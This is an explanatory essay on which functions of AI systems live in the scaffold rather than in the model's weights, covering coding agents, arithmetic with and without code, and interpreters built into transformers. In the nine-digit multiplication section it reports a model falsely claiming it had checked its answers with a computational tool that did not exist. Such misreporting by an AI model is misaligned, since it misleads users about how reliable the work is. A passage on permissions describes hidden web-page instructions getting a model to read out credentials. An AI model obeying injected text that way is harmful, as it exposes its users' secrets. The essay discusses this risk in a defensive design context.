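# Functions of AI systems that still sit outside the model's weights

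## What a scaffold does and what absorption into the weights means

An AI system such as a coding assistant has two main parts. One is a trained model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. The other is ordinary software around the model, which feeds it documents, runs the programs it writes, keeps records and sometimes starts more copies of the model. Engineers call this software a scaffold or, in many papers, a "harness". The division of work between the two has changed more than once. Trained models now do some jobs that scaffolds did in 2022. Other jobs, such as exact computation, keeping facts up to date and remembering a user from one week to the next, still happen mostly outside the model.

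Some people see the functions that remain outside the weights as a sign of what models lack, and so as a reason to doubt that AI will become dangerous. Whether that inference holds depends on why each function is outside, and the reasons vary considerably.

### The basic parts

A model's weights are the numbers inside it, typically billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights normally stay fixed after release.

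Models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic says a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. To produce one token, a computer runs the input through the model's layers once, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the text and runs the layers again for the next one. The layers run one after another and their number is fixed, so every token gets the same number of sequential steps, however hard the question is.

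That explains why writing out its working helps a model. If the model has to answer a long word problem immediately, it has only one pass to work out how the answer begins. If it writes 300 tokens of intermediate text first, it gets 300 more passes, and each can use the text generated so far. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

All of it has to fit into the context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, input and output combined. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text used in training. The window does not carry anything over from one call to the next by itself. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company's API is stateless, so even in an ordinary chat the scaffold has to resend the earlier conversation at every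 turn.

A model can only emit text, so it acts on the world through tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format, such as a request to run a command. The scaffold recognizes the format, runs the command and pastes the result into the context window, where the next forward pass can read it. Without the scaffold, the bare model can still write a chain of thought, but it has no tools, no stored notes and no software calling it repeatedly.

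### A coding agent at work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic's documentation clearly distinguishes the scaffold (Claude Code) from the model inside it (Claude). Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix how a small booking program reads dates, and to correct the manual if it is wrong.

Before the model produces any tokens, the scaffold, Claude Code, copies notes from disk into the context window. It loads the project notes, a text file of conventions that the developers wrote. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a second file with notes from earlier sessions. The weights supply the ability to read the notes and act on them.

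Next the model writes a plan to find the function that reads dates, fix it, run the tests, and check the manual. The weights produce the plan, but it exists only as text in the context window. When the window fills up, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary (compaction), and early details can disappear.

To edit the file, the model emits a tool call with the old line and the new one. The weights determine which line to change and what replaces it. The scaffold checks the developer's permission settings, takes a snapshot of the file so the developer can undo the change, and writes the edit to disk.

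The tests then run on an ordinary processor. The model chose the command and will interpret any error message, but it doesn't work out whether the tests pass. Suppose one fails because the new function ignores time zones. The error message enters the context window, the model edits the code again, and this time the tests pass.

The manual is 200 pages long, so the model hands it to a subagent, another copy of the model with its own context window. The main copy writes the assignment. The scaffold starts the subagent and passes back only a summary, so the 200 pages never enter the main copy's context window.

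At the end of the task, the model writes a one-line note that these tests assume Greenwich time, and the scaffold saves it to the notes file. The task changed none of the model's weights, so tomorrow's session will start with the same weights and a fresh context window. The note will affect that session only because the scaffold loads it again.

### Know-how and resource

Most of those steps needed both a resource and know-how. The scaffold supplies the resource, such as a file store, a processor or further copies of the model. Know-how is the learned ability to decide when and how to use the resource. Training can put the know-how into the weights while the resource stays outside, so a model that has learned to write good notes still needs a disk to store them on.

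Measurements also distinguish the resource a scaffold provides from the model's ability to use it. Anthropic ran three of its models with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The later models are better at searching in general, so better summaries can't account for the entire rise, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that extra resources help little when a model can't use them.

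The notes two models kept while playing Pokémon are a more everyday example of the same thing. Both models had the same kind of folder to write in. After 14,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, one of them a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

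*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a tighter comparison. Small open models went through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with either an informative scaffold or a sparse one. The models trained with the sparse scaffold then received the informative one. For one model with seven billion weights, training with the informative scaffold beat adding it later by 20.7 points in one version and 22.5 in another. The scaffold was the same at test time, so the difference must lie in what the weights had learned about using it. In a smaller model, an extra round of training with a fifth of the original budget closed part of the gap.

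### How "think step by step" moved into the weights

Absorption means training a model to do by itself what a scaffold used to do for it. The best-known case is step-by-step reasoning. In 2022 researchers found that a model solved more problems if the prompt contained worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, or just an instruction to think step by step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites two of those papers, by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues, among the work that showed how much the input alone could change a model's behavior. At that stage the technique was part of the scaffold, because a person or a program had to add the words to the prompt, and without them the model often answered right away.

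Reinforcement learning made the phrase unnecessary. In outline, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that ended correctly more likely. Attempts that lay out the steps and go back to fix mistakes tend to end correctly more often, so training strengthens those habits without anyone having to specify what good reasoning looks like. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) names OpenAI's o1 as the first reasoning model. It arrived near the end of 2024 and reasoned at length with no such prompt. According to Anthropic, in newer Claude models the model also determines how much it reasons at each step, within an effort level that the user sets.

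The know-how is now in the weights, but the reasoning tokens still take up room in the context window, add time and expense, and require a forward pass each. Reaching the same answer in a single pass, without reasoning tokens, would be a further kind of absorption, but the model's fixed number of layers limits how far it could go.

Compaction seems to be following the same route. McAteer quotes OpenAI's announcement, which calls GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction." Training can improve the summary, but software still has to clear the old window and open the new one.

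### Four reasons a function may be outside

Sometimes a function stays outside the weights only because nobody has tried to train it in, or because the attempts so far haven't worked. Evidence of this would be a model that, after suitable training and at the same size, does as well without the scaffold as with it. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) comes close to showing this. It uses a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another model or system (the teacher). Here the teacher was the model working inside a scaffold. After training, the students did as well or better alone. On a set of legal tasks, the scaffold had drafted a criminal charge and then checked it against retrieved cases. The trained model compared candidate charges by itself, and putting the scaffold back made its performance worse, because the retrieved cases often clustered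 around obvious but wrong charges.

New releases provide looser evidence of the same kind. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold reset the context window. Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets "had become dead weight." Too much changes between two releases to tell which part of the training removed the tendency, but its disappearance does show that the function didn't have to sit outside the weights.

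Some functions stay outside the weights because the outside version is cheaper, faster or makes fewer errors, even though the model could do the job itself. In these cases both versions should work, the outside one should take less money or time per correct answer, and the balance should shift as prices and models change. As a sensible rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping facts that change quickly in an outside store, since constant retraining is impractical and can damage other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Stable, general abilities such as understanding language belong in the weights, where they need no lookup. Retrieval also has drawbacks, because every retrieved document adds delay and takes up part of the context window. Code can reduce the amount of text the model has to read. For example, a model can read a long table row by row, but a few lines of code can process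 it with far fewer tokens. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6% once the model could write code to filter the output of its tools before that output reached the context window.

The claim that a scaffold is necessary is much stronger and needs a proof that no model of a given size, running a given number of steps, can perform the function alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a setting in which a model provably cannot absorb its scaffold, under standard assumptions about what such models can compute. The result may not apply to a larger model, or to the same model with a longer chain of thought. Experiments can support a claim of necessity if students of the teacher's size keep failing as their training data grows, while a larger student, or one with more steps, succeeds. A failed training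 run proves very little by itself, since insufficient training could explain it just as well.

Finally, people may choose to keep a function outside the weights so that they can inspect it, delete something from it or forbid an action. A sign of this is that developers keep the function outside even after models can do it, and accept some drawbacks. For example, in the first version of the system that Anthropic describes, code from the model ran in the same container as the access credentials, so hostile instructions hidden in, say, a web page could expose the credentials just by getting the model to read them out. The engineers moved the credentials to where that code could not reach them. They considered narrowing what each credential allowed, but that would have relied on a guess about what Claude could not do with a limited one. Such guesses become less reliable as models improve, which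 strengthens the case for keeping this function outside.

McAteer expects models to absorb nearly all of the scaffold but makes an exception for permissions: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." Zhou and colleagues argue that training makes forbidden behavior less probable, whereas a rule in the interface can block it every time.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. A shop's customer records stay outside the weights because they change every day, which is a matter of cost, and because a customer may ask the shop to delete them, which is a matter of choice. If one reason went away, the other would still apply.

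### Outward or inward

Researchers describe the recent history of scaffolds and weights in two opposite ways. In their review of April 2026, Zhou and colleagues describe a movement outward from the weights. At first, developers improved systems by making models bigger and training them more. Then they turned to the context, which includes prompts, worked examples and retrieved documents. Since then they have turned to the scaffold, which includes lasting memory, written procedures that a model can load when it needs them, standard formats for tool use, and approval steps. Zhou and colleagues base their explanation on Donald Norman's work on how objects help people think. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling with the easy one of recognizing, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, a model can use a fact from a document in its context window without having that fact in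 its weights.

This is persuasive as an account of where engineers have put their effort. It is weaker as evidence about where ability has to be, because the review includes no new experiments and people build scaffolds for whatever models can't do yet. Zhou and colleagues also allow that improvements in the model can reduce what the scaffold has to do. A model that reliably produces well-formed output needs less checking, and one with a larger usable context window can manage with a simpler memory.

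*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that supports the case for moving functions into the weights. Models built machine-learning programs for past competitions on Kaggle, a public contest site, under different scaffolds, with the model, hardware and time held fixed. The largest gain by far came from letting the model read and write files and run commands instead of replying with a finished script. Once the model had these abilities, the choice among four search strategies made no significant difference, and neither subagents nor parallel copies produced a significant gain. Removing the imposed search and letting the model work in one long session raised the share of competitions in which it won medals. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, that share was 62.5%, against 47.1% for the best of the elaborate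 scaffolds.

Under the heading "Post-training ate the harness," Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training on coding-agent tasks now teaches models to do what those scaffolds used to make them do. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the direct evidence comes from one family of models. Preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing from access to files and commands, while the final versions, which had much more of that training, clearly gained. The 24-hour runs were expensive, so they ran each task only three or four times, and many of the differences have wide error margins. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate scaffolds was still ahead on average.

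This experiment contradicts the review less than it first appears to, once know-how is distinguished from resources. The biggest gain came from resources, in this case files and a command line, while strong models no longer needed outside know-how in the form of rules for what to try next.

Scores from software repair also suggest that the scaffold matters less for stronger models, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the narrower range pools two models and covers just three scaffolds, and scores have less room to differ near the top of a test. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models gained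 less from a scaffold when repairing reported faults, but more on open-ended work across a whole code base.

That fits what an engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 after building whole applications with a scaffold of several agents. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the scaffold to divide the work into short stages. But it still attempted too little without a separate planner, and a separate tester still caught serious gaps, such as a record button in a music program that took no input from the microphone. The engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds changes as models improve but does not shrink. When Anthropic later designed a service meant to outlast any particular scaffold, it built in only what it expected Claude to keep needing: a lasting record of the session, a place to run code, and a way to connect many copies of the model to many such places.

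## Arithmetic by running code

When a user asks an AI system to multiply two long numbers, the model will often write a one-line program, which the scaffold runs on an ordinary processor. Exact calculation is probably the most familiar job that AI systems do outside the weights. Skeptics often cite models' arithmetic errors, because it seems strange that a system that can prove theorems would get a sum wrong. But models have become much better at arithmetic, and how much they still need to run code depends on the length of the numbers and whether the model can write out its working.

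### Why long multiplication is hard

The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Multiplying two n-digit numbers therefore takes n² small products, or 16 for four-digit numbers, 81 for nine-digit numbers and 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. The method then adds the products in columns, and each column can pass a carry to the column on its left.

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, we work from right to left. The units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column gives 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and the carry makes it 84, so we write 4 and carry 8. The hundreds column gives 4 × 8 = 32, and the carry makes it 40, so the answer is 4,042. The leading digit is 4 rather than 3 because of that last carry, but a model normally writes from left to right, so it has to produce the 4 before it has written anything else.

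When a model multiplies two long numbers, one layer can work on many pairs of digits at the same time. But the model also has to combine the products and pass the carries along, and a single forward pass may not have enough layers for that. A chain of thought provides more passes. With code, the model only has to copy the two numbers into a program and copy the result out.

There are three conditions to distinguish: no chain of thought, chain of thought without tools, and code execution. People who claim that AI can't do arithmetic often don't say which one they mean.

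### Answers without any working

When older models answered directly, their accuracy dropped sharply at about four digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplication problems right but only 4% of four-digit ones.

To find out why, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch on four-digit multiplication. After ordinary training on about 80,000 problems, a two-layer model got fewer than 1% of the products completely right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right, but it never learned the middle ones, which depend on the most digit pairs.

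Either of two changes to the training fixed this. The first began with examples that included the written working, meaning the partial products and running sums. After each round of training, the team removed eight more tokens of working, until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer model then got 100% right with no working. The second change added a small attachment to the network that had to predict the column's running total, including the carry, at every digit of the answer, and the training penalized its errors. The model then got 99% right without any written steps at any stage.

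Bai and colleagues then examined the model that had learned from the disappearing steps. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products at particular positions in the text. Its second layer retrieves the products for the current column. The model represents digits as combinations of waves, which place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The model that failed had no such structure.

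The successful models had the same size and architecture as the failed one, so the failed model clearly lacked this function only because it hadn't had the right training. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article on the study, gets this slightly wrong when it says that a model gets stuck "without an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information".

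Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication itself is not hard for a network. Wei laid out the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, so that every later step involved only neighboring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule from numbers of two to six binary digits, then got every test right up to 4,096 digits. But I read this result fairly narrowly.

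The grid already contained the digit products, and the network had to run about once per digit. A transformer given the same grid failed on longer numbers. The rule is simple, but applying it takes more steps for longer numbers, which a model can carry out in a chain of thought but not in a single pass.

The large commercial models have mostly closed the four-digit gap. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda gave 13 models 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K2.5 92.0%. Others scored far lower, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.7% and GPT-5.2 at 33.2%. These figures are a poor guide to which model is best, because the team could not control how each provider ran its model. On a few services, including the one for GPT-5.5,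 they also could not force the answer to start immediately, which could skew the scores. But the results do show that some current models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working.

The same models' scores varied much more on expressions with five to seven nested operations, where one result feeds into the next. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of these right, but Qwen3.5-397B, the best at multiplication, got only 18.9%. Evidently, a model that can multiply in one pass can't necessarily do several operations in a row in one pass.

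Small models still often get arithmetic wrong when they answer directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with roughly one to three billion weights on products of up to three digits by four, and the models got between 25% and 61% right. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. The model had apparently computed the answer's rough size and some of its properties.

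### How errors add up

Writing out the working solves the problem of too few steps, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 5,000 steps it is below 1%.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun posted a version of this model of errors in 2023. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model can complete tasks of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success probability of at least s. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.99%, an improvement that would barely show up on a test of single steps, extends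 that length to about 6,900 steps.

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 pairs for each length. Without code, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. The models either misaligned the two numbers, as if they had shifted one by a few places, or carried incorrectly when a column added up to exactly 9 or 10.

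Errors on the borderline carries were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it should get a sum containing n of these carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15, so a model that gets 1% of them wrong should get roughly 86% of such sums right. For several models, this prediction was close to where the first carry error occurred.

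The misalignments came at least partly from GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It cuts numbers into groups of three digits, which leaves a shorter group at the end unless the number's length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three.

These results are harder to assign to one condition. The models were told to write just the answer, but some can reason in hidden text first, and the paper does not report how much they did. The results are best read as a measure of what users got from 2025 models when they asked for a sum without code.

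### Why checking weakens the estimate

The 37% figure assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that is mostly addition. The model was given a list of words with a number for each, and had to look up one word after another and keep a running total. When the team planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models that answered directly, including larger ones, made more new errors. So without a chain of thought, the simple formula can overestimate the chance of success. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not make more errors, even when every earlier total was wrong.

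Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in one go. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, could not get past six. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176 while still getting at least 80% of the totals right. If the simple formula applied, that would mean about one error in 9,750 steps, though the model may have made more errors and fixed some of them.

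This result is a reason to be careful with claims about permanent limits. Patil and colleagues asked seven models to work step by step through sums of small products such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. Accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products for all seven, regardless of model size, and Patil and colleagues treat this as a hard constraint of the architecture. The tasks are not identical, but the running total over 2,176 numbers makes it more likely that those models lacked suitable training.

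Checking attacks the second assumption, that mistakes stay uncorrected. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes just over a million moves. A scaffold made a separate call to the model for every move and repeated the call until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote comes out right with probability

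pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The 1,000-step calculation then succeeds 99.9% of the time instead of 37%.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the vote will confirm it. The same goes for a model that checks its own working in a chain of thought. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that such checking helps if the checks are accurate enough. In its experiments, models with only a few million weights matched large language models at multiplication by checking their steps. However, reinforcement learning made the models check more often without making the checks much more accurate.

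*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure that retries each step until a check accepts the result. More retries make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the share of accepted results that are wrong. In the worst case, where the model can't repair an error after the check accepts it, a 1,000-step calculation succeeds 95% of the time only if fewer than about one in 20,000 accepted steps is wrong. That is demanding, but the model's error rate before checking can be far higher.

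Liu and colleagues also gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of several arithmetic problems with up to ten digits. Every model solved every ordinary addition problem at least once. In base 7, where the multiplication method is the same but the tables are unfamiliar, the models failed to solve an average of 40% of the multiplication problems in 32 attempts. Practice with ordinary numbers probably accounts for much of the models' arithmetic ability, since multiplying in base 7 takes no more steps.

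### The nine-digit test

An informal test shows how much models have improved at multiplication using chain of thought without tools. In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), Anand asked models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models did best, solving six of the seven pairs, and no model solved the last one. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

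Some models used shortcuts that people use for mental arithmetic. For example, o3-mini replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766, which makes the multiplication easier. In the 2025 round, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had double-checked its results with a "reliable computational tool", but no such tool existed.

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is flawed on the hardest problem. In 2025 Anand computed the expected answer in JavaScript, which rounds very large whole numbers, so the answer key was wrong and a correct answer could have failed. He corrected it for 2026 but did not rerun the old models. The test, with five attempts at each of seven pairs, is also too small to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is wrong one time in fifty. Still, multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 digit products and many carries, and three models got it right in all five attempts.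 Models released since June 2026 may well do better on longer numbers.

### Is code necessary or only cheaper?

In the Google study of addition, one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed high while that of all the others fell. The few remaining errors were failures of know-how rather than of the processor, because the model either did not use the tool or miscopied the answer.

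Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a more general case for code. A model has a limited budget of tokens, B. They call a strategy feasible if the model has some chance of writing a complete solution that uses it and fits within B tokens, including the tool's input and output. To check ten million numbers one by one in words, the model would have to write something about each number, so the text would grow with the quantity of numbers. A loop of a few lines of code can do the same check, and its length stays the same however many numbers there are.

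A model with tools can do anything the same model can do without them, since it doesn't have to use them. For any budget, there is also a problem so large that the written-out version doesn't fit but the program does. This proves the theorem that, for any given budget, the model with tools has strictly more feasible strategies.

This argument about computing resources is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular problem is impossible for a model without tools. The theorem concerns a budget fixed in advance and a problem chosen to be too large for it, and a larger budget would make that problem feasible. The work of running the program also grows with the problem, just as the text does, but a processor needs far fewer resources to do each step than a model needs to write about it.

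Running code saves the model less writing in multiplication than in the loop example, because the model still has to copy the digits. To multiply two 100-digit numbers, it puts 200 digits into the program, gets about 200 back and repeats them in its answer, which makes about 600 digits in all, while writing out the schoolbook method would involve 10,000 digit products. For two-digit numbers, the program might be longer than the working.

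Lin and Xu also offer a proof that looks more like a proof of impossibility. It concerns a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. A model that can query the box gets the string immediately, whereas a model that can't has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This is true, but only because the second model lacks information that no amount of calculation could reveal, like a stranger's password. Real calculations don't depend on hidden information of this kind. Even the functions that cryptographers use in place of a random oracle, such as SHA-256, follow a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out step by step in text.

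The experiment compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 512 very hard competition problems. One version had gone through reinforcement learning with access to Python, and the other was the plain model without tools. Each had 256 attempts per problem and at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python and 1.8% only by the plain model. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the version with Python was about nine percentage points ahead.

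The conference abstract of *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* describes such problems as "fundamentally out of reach for pure-text models". The experiment can't support that claim, mainly because nobody gave the plain model ten times as many tokens to see whether the gap closed. The comparison also mixes the effect of the tool with that of the extra training, though this may not matter much, since earlier studies found that reinforcement learning on text alone adds little when a model has hundreds of attempts. The experiment does show that code helps a great deal at one model size and one budget.

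### Why developers still teach models to call code

Training models to use a calculator is useful even if the best ones can multiply nine-digit numbers by themselves, most obviously because it lowers the price of a calculation. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers in a chain of thought takes hundreds of tokens, and more if the model checks its work, while writing a program to do it takes a few dozen. The differences in token use and reliability both grow quickly with longer numbers.

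Code is also a much more general skill. A two-layer model learned to multiply with a running total as its training signal, but that signal would not help it find prime numbers or fit a curve to data. Bie and colleagues doubt that fixing such weaknesses one at a time is a practical way to build reliable general systems. A model that can write programs can do all of these tasks after one kind of training, and it can use libraries that programmers have already written and tested.

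Models also use code for more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu describe cases in which the model reasoned from the original problem to a simpler one and then used a program to search all the possibilities, or ran quick numerical experiments to see whether a conjecture was worth proving. A person can also read the program and run it again, which is a good reason to prefer code in accounting or engineering even where the model would get the same number by itself.

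Models still need training to use code well. Lin and Xu rewarded their model for calling code earlier. Its first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on a competition test stayed the same. A model also has to account for the limits of the tool it picks. Python keeps every digit of a large whole number, while ordinary JavaScript arithmetic would have repeated the mistake in Anand's answer key.

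With suitable training, some models can already do arithmetic on short numbers in their weights, so running code for it is now a convenience. Arithmetic on long numbers is still left to code because that takes less computation. Making a model better at arithmetic without code does little to change this, since the same improvement usually makes it better at writing the program.

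## Interpreters and circuits built into the weights

When a model calls Python, a program outside the model does the exact computation. Several researchers have tried to build such a program into the model so that the network carries out every step itself. Some wrote a compiler that calculates the weights by formula, without training examples. Others trained a network until its outputs matched those of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.

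A compiled network proves that a transformer of that size can do the job, but training might never find those weights. When a trained network does the job, we know that training can find weights that work, but because nobody designed them, we can only learn how reliable the network is by testing it.

The compiled approach goes back at least to 2023, when, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand and ran it in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. The input held both the program and its memory. A fixed number of layers was enough to emulate a simple computer, which showed that the approach works in principle.

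### How Percepta's interpreter runs a program

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta described a much faster design. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that earlier constructions often needed many steps for one operation of a real machine, whereas Percepta's needs at most five tokens per instruction. The network is a seven-layer transformer whose weights encode an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that ordinary compilers can translate C programs into.

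The program itself goes into the context window as tokens. A program to add 3 and 5 has instructions to load 3, load 5, add, and output the result. The network then writes a record of the run, called a trace, which contains the 3, the 5 and the 8. After each value, it also writes how the stack (the pile of values waiting for use) has changed. Loading a number puts one value on the stack, while addition removes two values and puts back their sum.

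An ordinary computer can overwrite its memory, but a transformer can only add tokens at the end, so the trace also has to serve as the memory. When the program needs a stored value, the network searches the trace for the latest entry with the right address. It tracks the height of the stack and its place in the program by adding up all the changes to each so far.

### Why two numbers per key make lookups fast

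These lookups use attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A transformer has many attention heads, each doing its own lookup. For each head, every earlier token has a key, a short list of numbers, and the current token has a query of the same length. The head scores each earlier token by multiplying its key and the query entry by entry and adding up the products. In Percepta's design, the head returns the value of the token with the highest score.

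Keys in large language models often have around a hundred numbers, but Percepta's have only two. An entry stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the query for address i is (i, 1). The score is therefore

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The i² is the same for every entry, so the score is highest where j equals i. If the network is looking up address 5 and the trace has entries for addresses 3, 5 and 8, their scores are 21, 25 and 16. A single number per key wouldn't be enough, because the largest or smallest key would always have the highest score. Two entries with the same address get the same score, so the network also needs a way to select the later one. Adding a tiny recency bonus to the key's second number would do this.

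Normally, a computer scores every earlier token each time it generates a new one, which takes about 500 billion scores per head for a trace of a million tokens. If each key has two numbers, we can treat it as a point on a plane and the query as a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction. It always lies on the outline of the set of points, where a rubber band stretched around them would touch. Along the outline, the score rises to a single peak and then falls, so the computer can check a point, see which way the score is rising, and discard the points on the other side. Repeated halving finds the highest-scoring key among a million points in about 20 rounds, so the time per lookup grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. Keys with three numbers allow a similar shortcut, but the advantage quickly disappears as keys get longer.

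Percepta reported more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and its interpreter ran a program that solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At five tokens per instruction, that is about 6,000 instructions per second, while a laptop running a program directly executes billions. Percepta has made it practical to run long programs inside a transformer, but a laptop is still the better choice when only the program's result matters.

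A compiler produced the weights, although Tzamos writes at one point that the model "learns an interpreter". Percepta Core, the company's public code page, describes the software as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". The network is only an interpreter, so it can't read a question in English or write the program it runs. Percepta would like to combine it with a large language model, but hasn't yet established how well large models work with such short keys.

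*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect and an AI system rebuilt the design from the article in about a day and a half. Their version had 12 operations and 964 compiled weights, and it matched an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. At 50,000 entries, lookups were 35 times faster than a full scan. A network they tried to train to do the same thing learned to fetch the right two numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably, and at best it got 39 of 50 traces completely right. The post attributes this to the training method, since the compiled weights worked immediately.

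### A trained interpreter

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) successfully trained an interpreter, probably in part because their programming language, MicroPy, has no built-in arithmetic. Its basic operations include choosing between two expressions and changing a property of an object. A program adds two numbers by working through their binary digits, so every step is either a lookup or the replacement of an expression with a simpler one. This avoids the one operation the other network failed to learn.

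The model is a standard transformer with 59.5 million weights. Each training example was a single step from a randomly generated program, and no program took more than 128 steps. Since random programs rarely reach unusual situations, a second generator picked a situation first and then built a program that would lead to it.

Take a program with two functions, foo and bar, that both return whatever they receive. The task is to evaluate foo(bar(obj1)). The model's input contains the definitions of both functions and a numbered list of expressions, including

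Exp1 = bar(obj1)
Exp2 = foo(Exp1)

The input ends with a marker that opens a call, followed by Exp2. The model looks up Exp2 and emits an arrow, the definition foo(Exp1) and a marker that closes the call. That completes one step, and the model stops.

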